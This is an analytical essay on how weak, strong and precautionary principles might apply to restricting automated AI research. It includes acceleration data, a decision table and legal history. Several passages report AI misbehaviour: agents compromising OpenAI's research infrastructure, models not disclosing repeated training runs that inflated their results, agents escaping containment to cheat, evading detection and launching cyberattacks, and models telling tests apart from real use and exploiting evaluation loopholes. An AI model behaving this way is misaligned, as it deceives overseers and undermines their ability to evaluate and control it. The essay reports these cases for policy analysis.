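# Weak, strong and catastrophic versions of the precautionary principle applied to AI acceleration

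## Automated AI research and the idea of precaution

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting on a serious threat before anyone has proved it is real. The idea comes from environmental policy, and states have since written it into treaties and laws on health, food safety and trade. It also bears on governments' current decision about whether to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers. People who favour restriction expect automation to bring AI acceleration, meaning faster progress in AI capabilities. They fear that acceleration could end in loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. Nobody has proved that it will, and restriction has dangers of its own, above all that rival states carry on and pull ahead.

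The precautionary principle has several versions, which call for different actions. Under weak versions, lack of certainty is not a valid reason to postpone protective measures. Strong versions require protective measures when harm is possible, and whoever proposes the activity must show that it is safe. Catastrophic versions apply only to threats of catastrophe. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based another version on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Under this version, decision-makers should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when certain conditions hold.

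### How automation could speed up AI research

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The research group Epoch AI sorted the research done at companies that build them into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. It then split the phases into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

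Automated AI research works as a loop. A researcher hands an experiment to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. The agent often finishes sooner than a person would, and the researcher can run several agents at once. More experiments yield more improvements to the next model, which is then a better agent, so the next round goes faster. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites some economists' models of this process in which many years of progress at the current rate fit into months. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a related scenario, the "software-only intelligence explosion", in which improvements to AI software sustain themselves without any increase in the stock of computer chips.

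Because of bottlenecks, a company can automate a great deal of its research and speed up by much less than the share of automated work suggests. If coding takes half the time needed for an improvement and agents make coding ten times as fast, the total time falls only to 55% of what it was, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that in its own laboratory the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power may become a tighter limit as other limits ease.

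One reason to fear that safety work would fall behind is that capability research often has a score to improve, while much safety research depends on judgement about which questions matter and whether an answer can be trusted. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgement by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. The test is small and covers judging proposals rather than doing the research, but it suggests a weakness in the work that would have to keep up with capability research.

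Agents also become harder to supervise as they grow more capable and more numerous. OpenAI wrote in September that it could not assume progress in alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and safety would keep pace. On July 20 it had temporarily shut down part of its training system after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Yet OpenAI also gives safety as a reason to automate, since an automated AI researcher could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. The two camps disagree mainly about whether automation will help safety research at least as much as capability research. If it does, acceleration need not widen the gap between them. If it helps capability research first, the most capable systems will arrive while the methods for controlling them are still immature.

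### How far automation has come

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output, and in the preceding six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

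OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) found that agents' unaided success rate on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the report notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate as well as having better agents. Success also varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which means writing software that runs a trained model.

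Researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

None of these figures measures the pace of progress itself. METR tried to measure it at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), that estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of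 the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, an acceleration that already shows up in the quality of the models is stronger evidence than any count of agent hours.

Two studies from October 2026 examined whether AI can do more in research than carry out instructions, and they appear to contradict each other. TasteVal measures experimental research taste, meaning how well a researcher picks experiments and draws conclusions from them. To separate taste from coding skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had the model under test only describe experiments and read the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had a budget of 40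 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to attempt the eight tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

Their measure, the compute multiplier, is a ratio. If the human standard reaches a given score after 20 hours of computing and a model needs only 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A second measure, the quality of the final result regardless of how much computing it took, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The models have become much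 quicker at matching an expert's result, but their ability to go beyond it has improved only steadily. The tasks also favour AI somewhat, since Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to be easy to verify, with quick feedback.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test that Epoch AI ran on whole research projects. The researchers asked two models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method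 look better by chance, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still did not fully solve the task.

The results are consistent, given how much of the project each test left to the model. In TasteVal, a person had already chosen the problem and built a reliable score, and another agent did the coding. Epoch AI's test left the model to find the idea, carry it out and report honestly on whether it worked. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to make the same distinction between tasks whose success is easy to verify and research whose success is not. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call progress exceptionally fast. The misleading write-ups matter for safety as well as speed,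 because if people have to recheck every result, either the checking slows research down or unreliable results get through.

### What a state could restrict

Proposed restrictions range from mandatory reporting, the mildest, to a complete stop. A state could require companies to publish how much of their research AI does, how often agents succeed and what incidents occur. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public knowledge of AI research automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Existing transparency laws do not focus on this automation. OpenAI itself has said that companies should have a duty to track their progress publicly. A reporting rule would slow research only through the effort of compliance, and its main use is to supply the evidence that a stricter rule would need.

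Outside evaluation goes further by having someone other than the company judge the evidence. METR voluntarily evaluated Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator can thus accept a company's overall conclusion and still dispute whether its models have reached a threshold for further safeguards. Such evaluation slows research only if a bad finding has consequences, such as a ban on using a model for further research.

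Caps on the pace of AI research would limit acceleration directly. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). They were asking for an option that a government could use later, a more modest request than an immediate cap. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

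A halt would stop AI research automation altogether, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. OpenAI took a far narrower step in the summer of 2026, pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A further restriction followed in August, when new security rules cut the computing power going to experiments on the strongest class of models by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Chips are valuable and flexible, so a cap or halt that covers only one kind of model or experiment may largely move the research elsewhere.

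### The early history of precaution

Calls for precaution arose partly because regulators had waited too long in earlier cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose danger to the lungs authorities disregarded because there was no scientific proof. By the time the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The precautionary principle takes its name from West German policy of the 1970s. Forests were deteriorating and the seas were polluted, but scientists could not yet say with confidence which substances were to blame. German lawmakers restricted suspect substances anyway, under the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which was translated as "precautionary principle" (*Vorsorge* means care taken in advance). In 1979 the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made a broader moral argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*.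 Jonas argued that technology had extended the reach of human action so far that ethics must now take account of effects on the distant future, and that people should act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

The principle reached international politics in 1982 with the United Nations' World Charter for Nature. Under the Charter, when people do not fully understand the possible adverse effects of activities, "the activities should not proceed". This standard is demanding because people fully understand the effects of few new technologies at the start. The two later texts that writers quote most often, the Rio Declaration of 1992 and the Wingspread statement of 1998, became the models for the weak and strong versions respectively.

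### The three parts of a precautionary principle

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson proposed a common structure for comparing the many formulations of the precautionary principle. It has three parts. The harm condition specifies how bad a threatened outcome must be. The evidence condition, which Manson called the knowledge condition, specifies how well supported the threat must be. The precaution, which Manson called the remedy, is the protective measure required. If an activity threatens an outcome that meets the harm condition, and the link between the activity and the outcome meets the evidence condition, then decision-makers ought to take the precaution.

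A simple example shows how the parts of a precautionary principle work. Suppose a state requires companies to report on their automation of AI research if that automation threatens loss of control and scientists can give a credible account of how that would come about. If the harm condition were broadened from loss of control to any serious harm to the public, the rule would cover many more cases, including fraud or a wave of cyberattacks, and dangers that nobody regards as catastrophic could trigger a reporting duty. If the harm condition remained loss of control but scientists had to have measured the danger in existing systems, the rule might have no force until very late, because nobody can observe a full loss of control in advance and correct it afterwards. If both original conditions remained but the rule required a halt instead of reporting, the same threat, on the same evidence, would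 stop the research.

Each change produces a different principle, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to another. The parts also affect one another's plausibility. Light evidence may be enough to justify a reporting rule, which does little harm if the threat turns out not to be real, but it is much harder to justify a halt on the same evidence. The bioethicist David Resnik's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, builds in this kind of balance. It calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and its criteria for a reasonable measure include being effective, cost-effective and proportionate to the threat. Resnik also distinguishes plausibility from probability. For him, a threat can be plausible because good scientific arguments support it, even when people think it almost certain not to happen.

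Precautionary principles can differ in their purpose as well as in what fills their three parts. Some guide the choice of action. Others guide belief, for instance by giving more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. A third kind sets a procedure, such as who must prove what before an activity goes ahead. A rule about automating AI research can combine these purposes, and disputes about it often arise because one side means a procedure and the other takes it to be a ban.

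### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, classifies situations by how much the person choosing knows. Under risk, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, the outcomes are known, but their probabilities are unknown or known only roughly. Under ignorance, some of the possible outcomes are themselves unknown. An engineer who chose asbestos for insulation before anyone suspected its effect on the lungs was choosing in ignorance, because lung disease was not among the known outcomes.

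These distinctions matter because the standard method of rational choice weights the value of each outcome by its probability, so it cannot be applied when probabilities are missing or too vague to use. Some philosophers offer precautionary principles as guidance for those cases.

AI research automation looks much more like uncertainty than risk. People can name the main outcomes, but their estimates of the chances shift with each new piece of evidence. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate of research taste into a published forecasting model, the model's probability that taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for the arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They present this as a naive substitution, but it shows how far a single benchmark moved the result. Better measurement may not settle matters soon, because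 the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The case also involves some ignorance, because a research process that runs several times faster than any before it may have effects that no one has yet thought of. A decision table cannot represent those effects, since it includes only outcomes that someone has listed.

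### An example table

A state's options can be reduced to three. It can let AI research automation continue, restrict it regardless of what other states do, or restrict it only if its rivals verifiably do the same. "Restrict" here means a cap or halt strict enough to prevent loss of control if every leading state adopts it. Reporting and outside evaluation alone would not be enough.

The outcome of each option depends on two facts that the state does not know. The first is whether unrestricted automation is safe or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that it leads to loss of control. The second is whether rivals would match restraint, restricting automation if the state does, or race on regardless. Together, these give four possible states of the world. The values in the table are invented for illustration, on a scale where 0 is permanent loss of control, 20 is dominance by a rival, and 100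 is early and safe benefits.

| Option | Safe, rivals match restraint | Safe, rivals race | Dangerous, rivals match restraint | Dangerous, rivals race |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Continue | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict alone | 70 | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| Restrict only if rivals verifiably do | 70 | 80 | 70 | 0 |

If the state continues and automation is safe, new medicines, cheaper goods and faster science come early. The value is 100 if rivals would have matched the state's restraint. It falls to 90 if they race, because the contest creates tension and removes part of the state's advantage. If automation is dangerous, continuing leads to loss of control and a value of 0 in both columns. Rivals' willingness to match restraint makes no difference in this case, because the state did not hold back.

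Restricting alone is worth 70 when automation is safe and rivals match, since everyone still gets the benefits later. The missing 30 points reflect the harm from delay, including deaths that an earlier medicine would have prevented. When automation is safe and rivals race, restricting alone is worth 20, because it prevents no harm and a rival gains dominance. When automation is dangerous and rivals match, restriction prevents loss of control, and the later benefits are again worth 70. The last column, where automation is dangerous and rivals race, is 0 because the rivals' automation is enough to cause loss of control, and a state's own restraint does not protect it from that.

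The conditional option gives the same 70 as restricting alone wherever rivals match, because the condition is met and the restriction takes effect. The two options differ when automation is safe and rivals race. The state then finds that its rivals have not restricted, so it automates too and escapes their dominance. The value is 80 rather than 90 because negotiation and inspection delayed the state's automation. If automation is dangerous and rivals race, the condition also fails, everyone automates, and the value is 0.

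The two values of 70 for restricting alone correspond to the same observable result. If a state restricts and its rivals follow, the benefits arrive later and no disaster occurs, whether automation was safe or dangerous. The state may never find out whether the restriction was necessary, and critics can always point to the harm from delay, while nobody can observe the disaster it may have prevented.

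Several simplifications keep the table small. Rivals' behaviour is fixed, although in practice one state's restraint, or its offer of restraint, might change what others do. Verification is always accurate. Danger is either present or absent, and a restriction that everyone follows removes it completely. The gap between 20 and 0 also reflects a moral judgement that life under a dominant rival is very bad but better than permanent loss of control. Someone who thinks that a tyranny armed with advanced AI could last for ever might put the two much closer together. How much that matters depends on the decision rule, since some rules use only the order of the outcomes and others also need the distances between them.

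## The weak version: uncertainty is no reason to wait

### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

Writers on precaution usually take the weak version from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The principle's first sentence commits states to apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", so a poor state may do less than a rich one. The second sentence defines the approach by barring states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Canada later copied this definition into its environmental protection law, according to committee testimony on openparliament.ca.

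The harm condition is "serious or irreversible" damage, and either property is enough. A wave of cyberattacks could be serious without being irreversible if the country recovered within a year. It is less clear how long damage must last to count as irreversible. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), a book-length defense of precaution, the philosopher Daniel Steel in effect treats damage as irreversible if recovery takes a long time. In a review of the book, Manson asked how long is too long. Loss of control meets the harm condition on any reading, since it leaves nobody able to correct the systems responsible.

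The phrase "full scientific certainty", part of the evidence condition, establishes that a state need not wait for complete proof, but not how much evidence turns a worry into a "threat". Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, found the same gap in the Wingspread statement. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, every risky activity counts as a threat, but if the standard is high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases for which its supporters wanted it. The word "full" also leaves a loophole. A minister could object that there is no good evidence at all, which is a stronger objection than a lack of full certainty, and a literal reader could accept it as a reason to wait.

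"Cost-effective" can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, a measure is cost-effective if nothing cheaper gives the same protection. If a government would learn as much about automated research from quarterly reports as from resident inspectors, the reports are the cost-effective choice, and nobody needs to know the probability of loss of control to establish this. On the broad reading, the benefits of a measure must exceed its costs, which depends on how likely the damage is. The narrow reading fits the purpose of the principle better, because the broad one would let a state postpone a measure by arguing that the probability is unknown and so nobody has shown the measure to be cost-effective.

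Principle 15 limits the reasons a state may give for delay but does not prescribe a particular action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such principles argumentative because they govern which arguments may be used in a decision. Suppose an official opposes a reporting rule for AI research automation because nobody has proved that automation leads to loss of control. Principle 15, extended from the environment to AI, rules out that argument. It does not apply if the official objects instead that companies would move their research abroad, or that the state needs its inspectors elsewhere.

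### The triviality objection

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar best known in this debate for attacking strong precaution, describes the weak versions in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) as ones "to which no reasonable person could object". People buy smoke detectors and fasten seat belts without proof that a fire or a crash is coming, and regulators may reasonably take precautions without proof too. Sunstein calls the weak versions important but sets them aside after a paragraph because they are not in dispute. Steel reports a harsher argument from other critics, that the weak version is true but trivial because nobody sensible demands complete certainty before taking precautions.

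Turner and Hartzell object instead that the principle is too easy to obey. They point out that someone who takes no precautions at all fully complies with it, as long as they do not cite scientific uncertainty as their justification. A government could therefore do nothing and give another reason, or none.

That reading of the text is correct, but its practical importance depends on whether the government has to explain itself. If it does, a minister who can no longer say "unproven" may have to say "too expensive", and other people can check a claim about expense. This matters most for cheap measures such as a reporting duty, because opponents have few other arguments once they can't cite lack of proof. Opponents of a halt can still point to its large and obvious costs.

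### Steel's reply

Steel answers the charge that the weak version is trivial by reading it as a restriction on decision rules. His "meta-precautionary principle" holds that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, so decision-makers should avoid any rule that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. The principle rules out setting a limit on arsenic in drinking water by a method that gives no answer until the science is settled, but it does not determine whether the limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion.

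The weak version mainly rules out relying on cost-benefit analysis alone. According to Steel, whom Manson quotes, such analysis supports a precaution only if someone can show that its expected benefits outweigh its expected costs, which nobody can do without probabilities.

The example table shows how this can stall a decision. Suppose the state knows that its rivals would match restraint. Restricting is then worth 70 whether automation is safe or dangerous, while continuing is worth 100 if it is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. If *p* is the probability of danger, continuing has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *p*), which is higher than 70 only when *p* is below 30%. If credible estimates of *p* fall on both sides of 30%, nobody can show that restricting has the higher expected value. A state that requires such a demonstration before it regulates will continue by default because of uncertainty.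 Many officials who would never say "we need complete certainty" work under rules like this, so the principle is less trivial than its critics suggest.

A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that an analyst may use a best guess for *p*. The meta-principle then no longer excludes the calculation, but it still excludes the demand that the numbers be well founded before anyone acts. It also permits several other rules, including maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and minimax regret, which chooses the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available result. Neither needs probabilities, and as Steel notes, they can recommend opposite things. The meta-principle therefore shortens the list of acceptable rules without choosing among them. Steel leaves that choice to further requirements, one of which is that a principle must not recommend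 against the same precaution it recommends.

### The record of late and early action

A rule against delay is worth having only if delay is a common mistake, and Steel argues from history that it is. He reasons that decision-makers who have repeatedly made one type of serious error should look for a corrective for it, and that in environmental policy the typical error has been to act late.

Much of the evidence is in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, two collections of case studies that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 and 2013. The first includes asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned of the harm from asbestos dust, but Britain did not ban the last type in use until 1999. The second covers DDT, vinyl chloride and mercury, among other hazards, according to the public health blog The Pump Handle. Its mercury case is Minamata in Japan, where doctors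 reported a strange nervous disease in 1956. University researchers had linked the disease to organic mercury by 1959, but the government did not officially blame waste from a local chemical factory until 1968.

Cases chosen because they went badly cannot show how often caution goes badly. Steel therefore also examined the cases that critics cite as excessive precaution. In many of them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators had imposed no rule. Where they had, the rule was usually narrow, did little harm and was easy to reverse. One supposed excess was a warning label that the United States required on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Steel explains the imbalance by arguing that the pressure to postpone action is stronger than the pressure to act when an influential party profits now and the harm is uncertain, far away or in the future.

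This record may carry over to AI only in part. Thomas Boyer's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2019) objects that Steel's history supports a principle only for catastrophes with a plausible mechanism in health and environmental policy, while Steel applies precaution more widely, even to preemptive war. Steel's explanation of the bias fits AI well enough, since a few powerful companies gain from AI research automation now, while loss of control is uncertain and lies in the future. The reassuring half of the record fits less well, because a label on a sweetener could be removed, but a state that restricts automation alone and falls behind a rival may have no way to catch up. The history also shows which way to correct but not by how much. Steel wants precaution in the science, in the choice of decision rule and in the rule itself, and Manson worries that this could overcorrect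 by counting the same harm two or three times.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of timing the "evidence dilemma". The report drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Principle 15 deals with the risk of waiting, and its only protection against acting too early is the phrase "cost-effective".

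The evidence is also uneven. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is now robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, but for risks from future capabilities it comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. In February they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, though the systems were improving in relevant areas. By September the evidence had grown. Bengio, who chairs the report, said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) that AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks. Such incidents make the threat much more credible, but they do not show that people would permanently lose the ability to stop the agents.

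Waiting makes most sense when better evidence is coming. With AI, that evidence may not come in time, or may become harder to get. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), which the United Nations published in July, warns that governments may get clear evidence only when it is too late to use it.

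Some developers have already acted without proof. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Many companies have also adopted what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which specify in advance what test result will trigger what response. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, covered AI self-improvement and required development to halt at the highest level of risk until safeguards met a set standard. Such commitments state how much evidence, short of certainty, is enough to require action, which Principle 15 does not. They work only if the tests can detect the capability in question, and most remain voluntary.

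### A veto in California

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI, and gave a lack of evidence as one reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and to be able to shut down models under their direct control. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and objected to a solution not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he announced at the same time that he would work with leading researchers to produce such an analysis.

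In the same letter, Newsom agreed that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. This is close to the weak version, and it supports Sunstein's view that hardly anyone rejects that version. The disagreement was over how much evidence short of a catastrophe is enough. Newsom did not ask for full certainty, so Principle 15, read literally, does not rule out his argument. Steel's meta-principle is stricter. Under it, waiting for an analysis is acceptable if the analysis has a deadline and an agreed standard for what would count as sufficient, and suspect if the wait could go on indefinitely. This wait ended, as California had adopted another law, SB 53, by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe it as setting transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting.

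Newsom had other objections too. The bill selected models by their size and cost, which he thought would miss small but dangerous systems and give the public a false sense of security. It also applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed only basic functions. The weak version permits both objections, because they concern whether the bill was a good measure. Without its points about missing evidence, the letter would still contain a complete case for the veto, whatever its merits. Turner and Hartzell's complaint therefore holds for a real decision in which the governor did have to give reasons.

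### Uncertainty about rivals

Advocates of restriction invoke the weak version most often, but it applies equally to the opposite concern, that a rival state could use advanced AI to become dominant. That would be serious and perhaps irreversible damage. Nobody knows for certain how fast rivals are automating their research or whether they would match another country's restraint. If lack of certainty is no reason to ignore loss of control, it is also no reason to ignore a rival's progress or to put off affordable measures such as better intelligence about foreign data centres and methods for verifying an agreement.

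In an older example from Sunstein, US Navy exercises may harm marine mammals, but suspending them may weaken military readiness. Both dangers are uncertain. The weak version can be applied to both without contradiction, because it only forbids officials to dismiss either danger as unproven. But it doesn't help them choose when a measure against one danger increases the other. For example, a state that speeds up its own automation to stay ahead of a rival may bring loss of control closer.

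The weak version therefore ranks none of the options in the example table. A state can comply by continuing, if its reason is that new medicines could save people who would die during a delay. It can also comply by restricting alone or by restricting only if its rivals verifiably do. But the weak version does not let the state delete a column for lack of proof. Without the two "dangerous" columns, continuing would be the best option whatever rivals did. If they match restraint, it scores 100, against 70 for either kind of restriction. If they race, it scores 90, against 20 for restricting alone and 80 for restricting conditionally. Without the two "rivals race" columns, the two kinds of restriction would score the same, and the state would have no reason to insist on verification. With all four columns, the choice depends on how much weight the state gives each one.

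## The strong version: proof of safety before proceeding

### The Wingspread statement

In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin, to define the precautionary principle. They agreed that precautionary measures should be taken when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Turner and Hartzell call this the closest thing to a canonical version of the principle.

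The Wingspread statement's conditions are easier to meet than those of the Rio Declaration. Rio requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage, while Wingspread covers a threat of any harm to health or the environment, even if scientists only partly understand its causes. A state that extended the statement to AI would have to respond to agents that write faulty hospital software as well as to loss of control. The statement also creates a duty to act. A government that does nothing for reasons other than scientific uncertainty complies with Rio's Principle 15 but breaches the Wingspread statement.

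The duty to take precautions doesn't by itself require anyone to stop, since a reporting rule is also a precaution. The statement became the model for the strong version because it also places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of the public. Turner and Hartzell point out that the duty does not imply this burden. A state could satisfy the duty by requiring companies to report incidents in automated research, and still require officials to prove that a system is dangerous before they restrict it.

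### What shifting the burden changes

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, which falls short of certainty. Similarly, a state can put the burden on AI developers without demanding zero risk. It might ask a developer to show that the chance of loss of control is below one in a hundred or one in a million, or accept an independent evaluator's judgement that the risk is low.

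How much expected value the rule gives up depends largely on the standard it sets. Suppose again that rivals would match restraint, so that in the example table continuing has the higher expected value whenever the probability of danger is below 30%. If the best estimate is 10%, continuing has an expected value of 90 and restricting 70. A rule that requires the developer to show a probability below 1% would still stop the research. Its defenders have to explain why the state should give up those 20 points. They might answer that the 10% estimate is too uncertain to rely on, or that the table's scale understates how bad permanent loss of control would be.

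Shifting the burden of proof to companies also gives them a reason to produce evidence. A company that must prove safety first loses money every month it lacks evidence, whereas one that can keep selling until the public proves harm gains little by paying for a study that might find it. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, has put the burden on companies since 2007. A firm that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with safety data before selling it. Under the older rules, firms could sell some 100,000 existing chemicals without testing them, and public authorities had to investigate any suspicion of harm.

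The argument for putting the burden of proof on companies is especially strong for AI research automation, because they hold nearly all the evidence. But a company with that burden wants evidence that will satisfy the regulator, and it may withhold results that won't. Drug companies have left unfavourable trials unpublished. Reversing the burden therefore works only if someone independent can see the underlying data, including the failed tests.

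### The European Commission's more moderate version

In February 2000 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, published a communication on how it would apply the precautionary principle. It requires stronger evidence than Wingspread does. Officials must first carry out a preliminary scientific evaluation, and it must show "reasonable grounds for concern" that the effects may be inconsistent with the level of protection the Union has chosen. The Commission leaves the choice of that level to politicians.

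The communication also sets limits on precautionary measures, which must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike, and take account of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. The Commission warns against aiming for zero risk. Measures are provisional, so officials must review them as new data arrive, and each measure should make clear who has to produce those data. The Commission notes that medicines, pesticides and food additives already need approval before sale, which puts the burden of proof on the producer. For other products, authorities may shift the burden to the producer case by case, but the Commission rejects this as a general rule.

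A state following the Commission could cap AI research automation, make the companies responsible for supplying evidence, and set a date for deciding whether to keep, loosen or tighten the cap. The date would have to be soon. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks within seven months, so an annual review could rely on evidence about systems no longer in use. Proportionality is harder to apply, because the state has to choose before it knows whether the danger of losing control is real. A halt might be proportionate if the danger is real but far too strict if it is a false alarm.

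### The vagueness objection

Turner and Hartzell argue that the Wingspread statement leaves all three parts of the principle vague, and that every attempt to make it more precise also makes it less plausible. They start with who must act and who must bear the burden. The phrase "should be taken" has no agent, so they try assigning the duty to whoever is "doing or contributing to" the activity. But "contributing" is also vague, since it might include shoppers who buy genetically modified food or a government that fails to regulate it. In the case of AI, contributors could include the company that runs the agents, the cloud provider that rents out the chips and the customers whose subscriptions pay for both. A statute can settle the legal question by naming the developer, but other people will still bear some of the burden, such as patients who wait longer for a new medicine.

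It is also unclear which research counts as automated. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the US government track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". A strict reading of "autonomously" would exclude most current work, since OpenAI's research intern works under human direction and people often step in during its longer tasks. Without that word, the definition might cover any engineer who accepts a line of code from an AI assistant. A regulator could choose a definition between these extremes based on the task, for example by covering projects in which AI chooses the experiments, but companies would then have a reason to keep a person nominally in charge of that choice.

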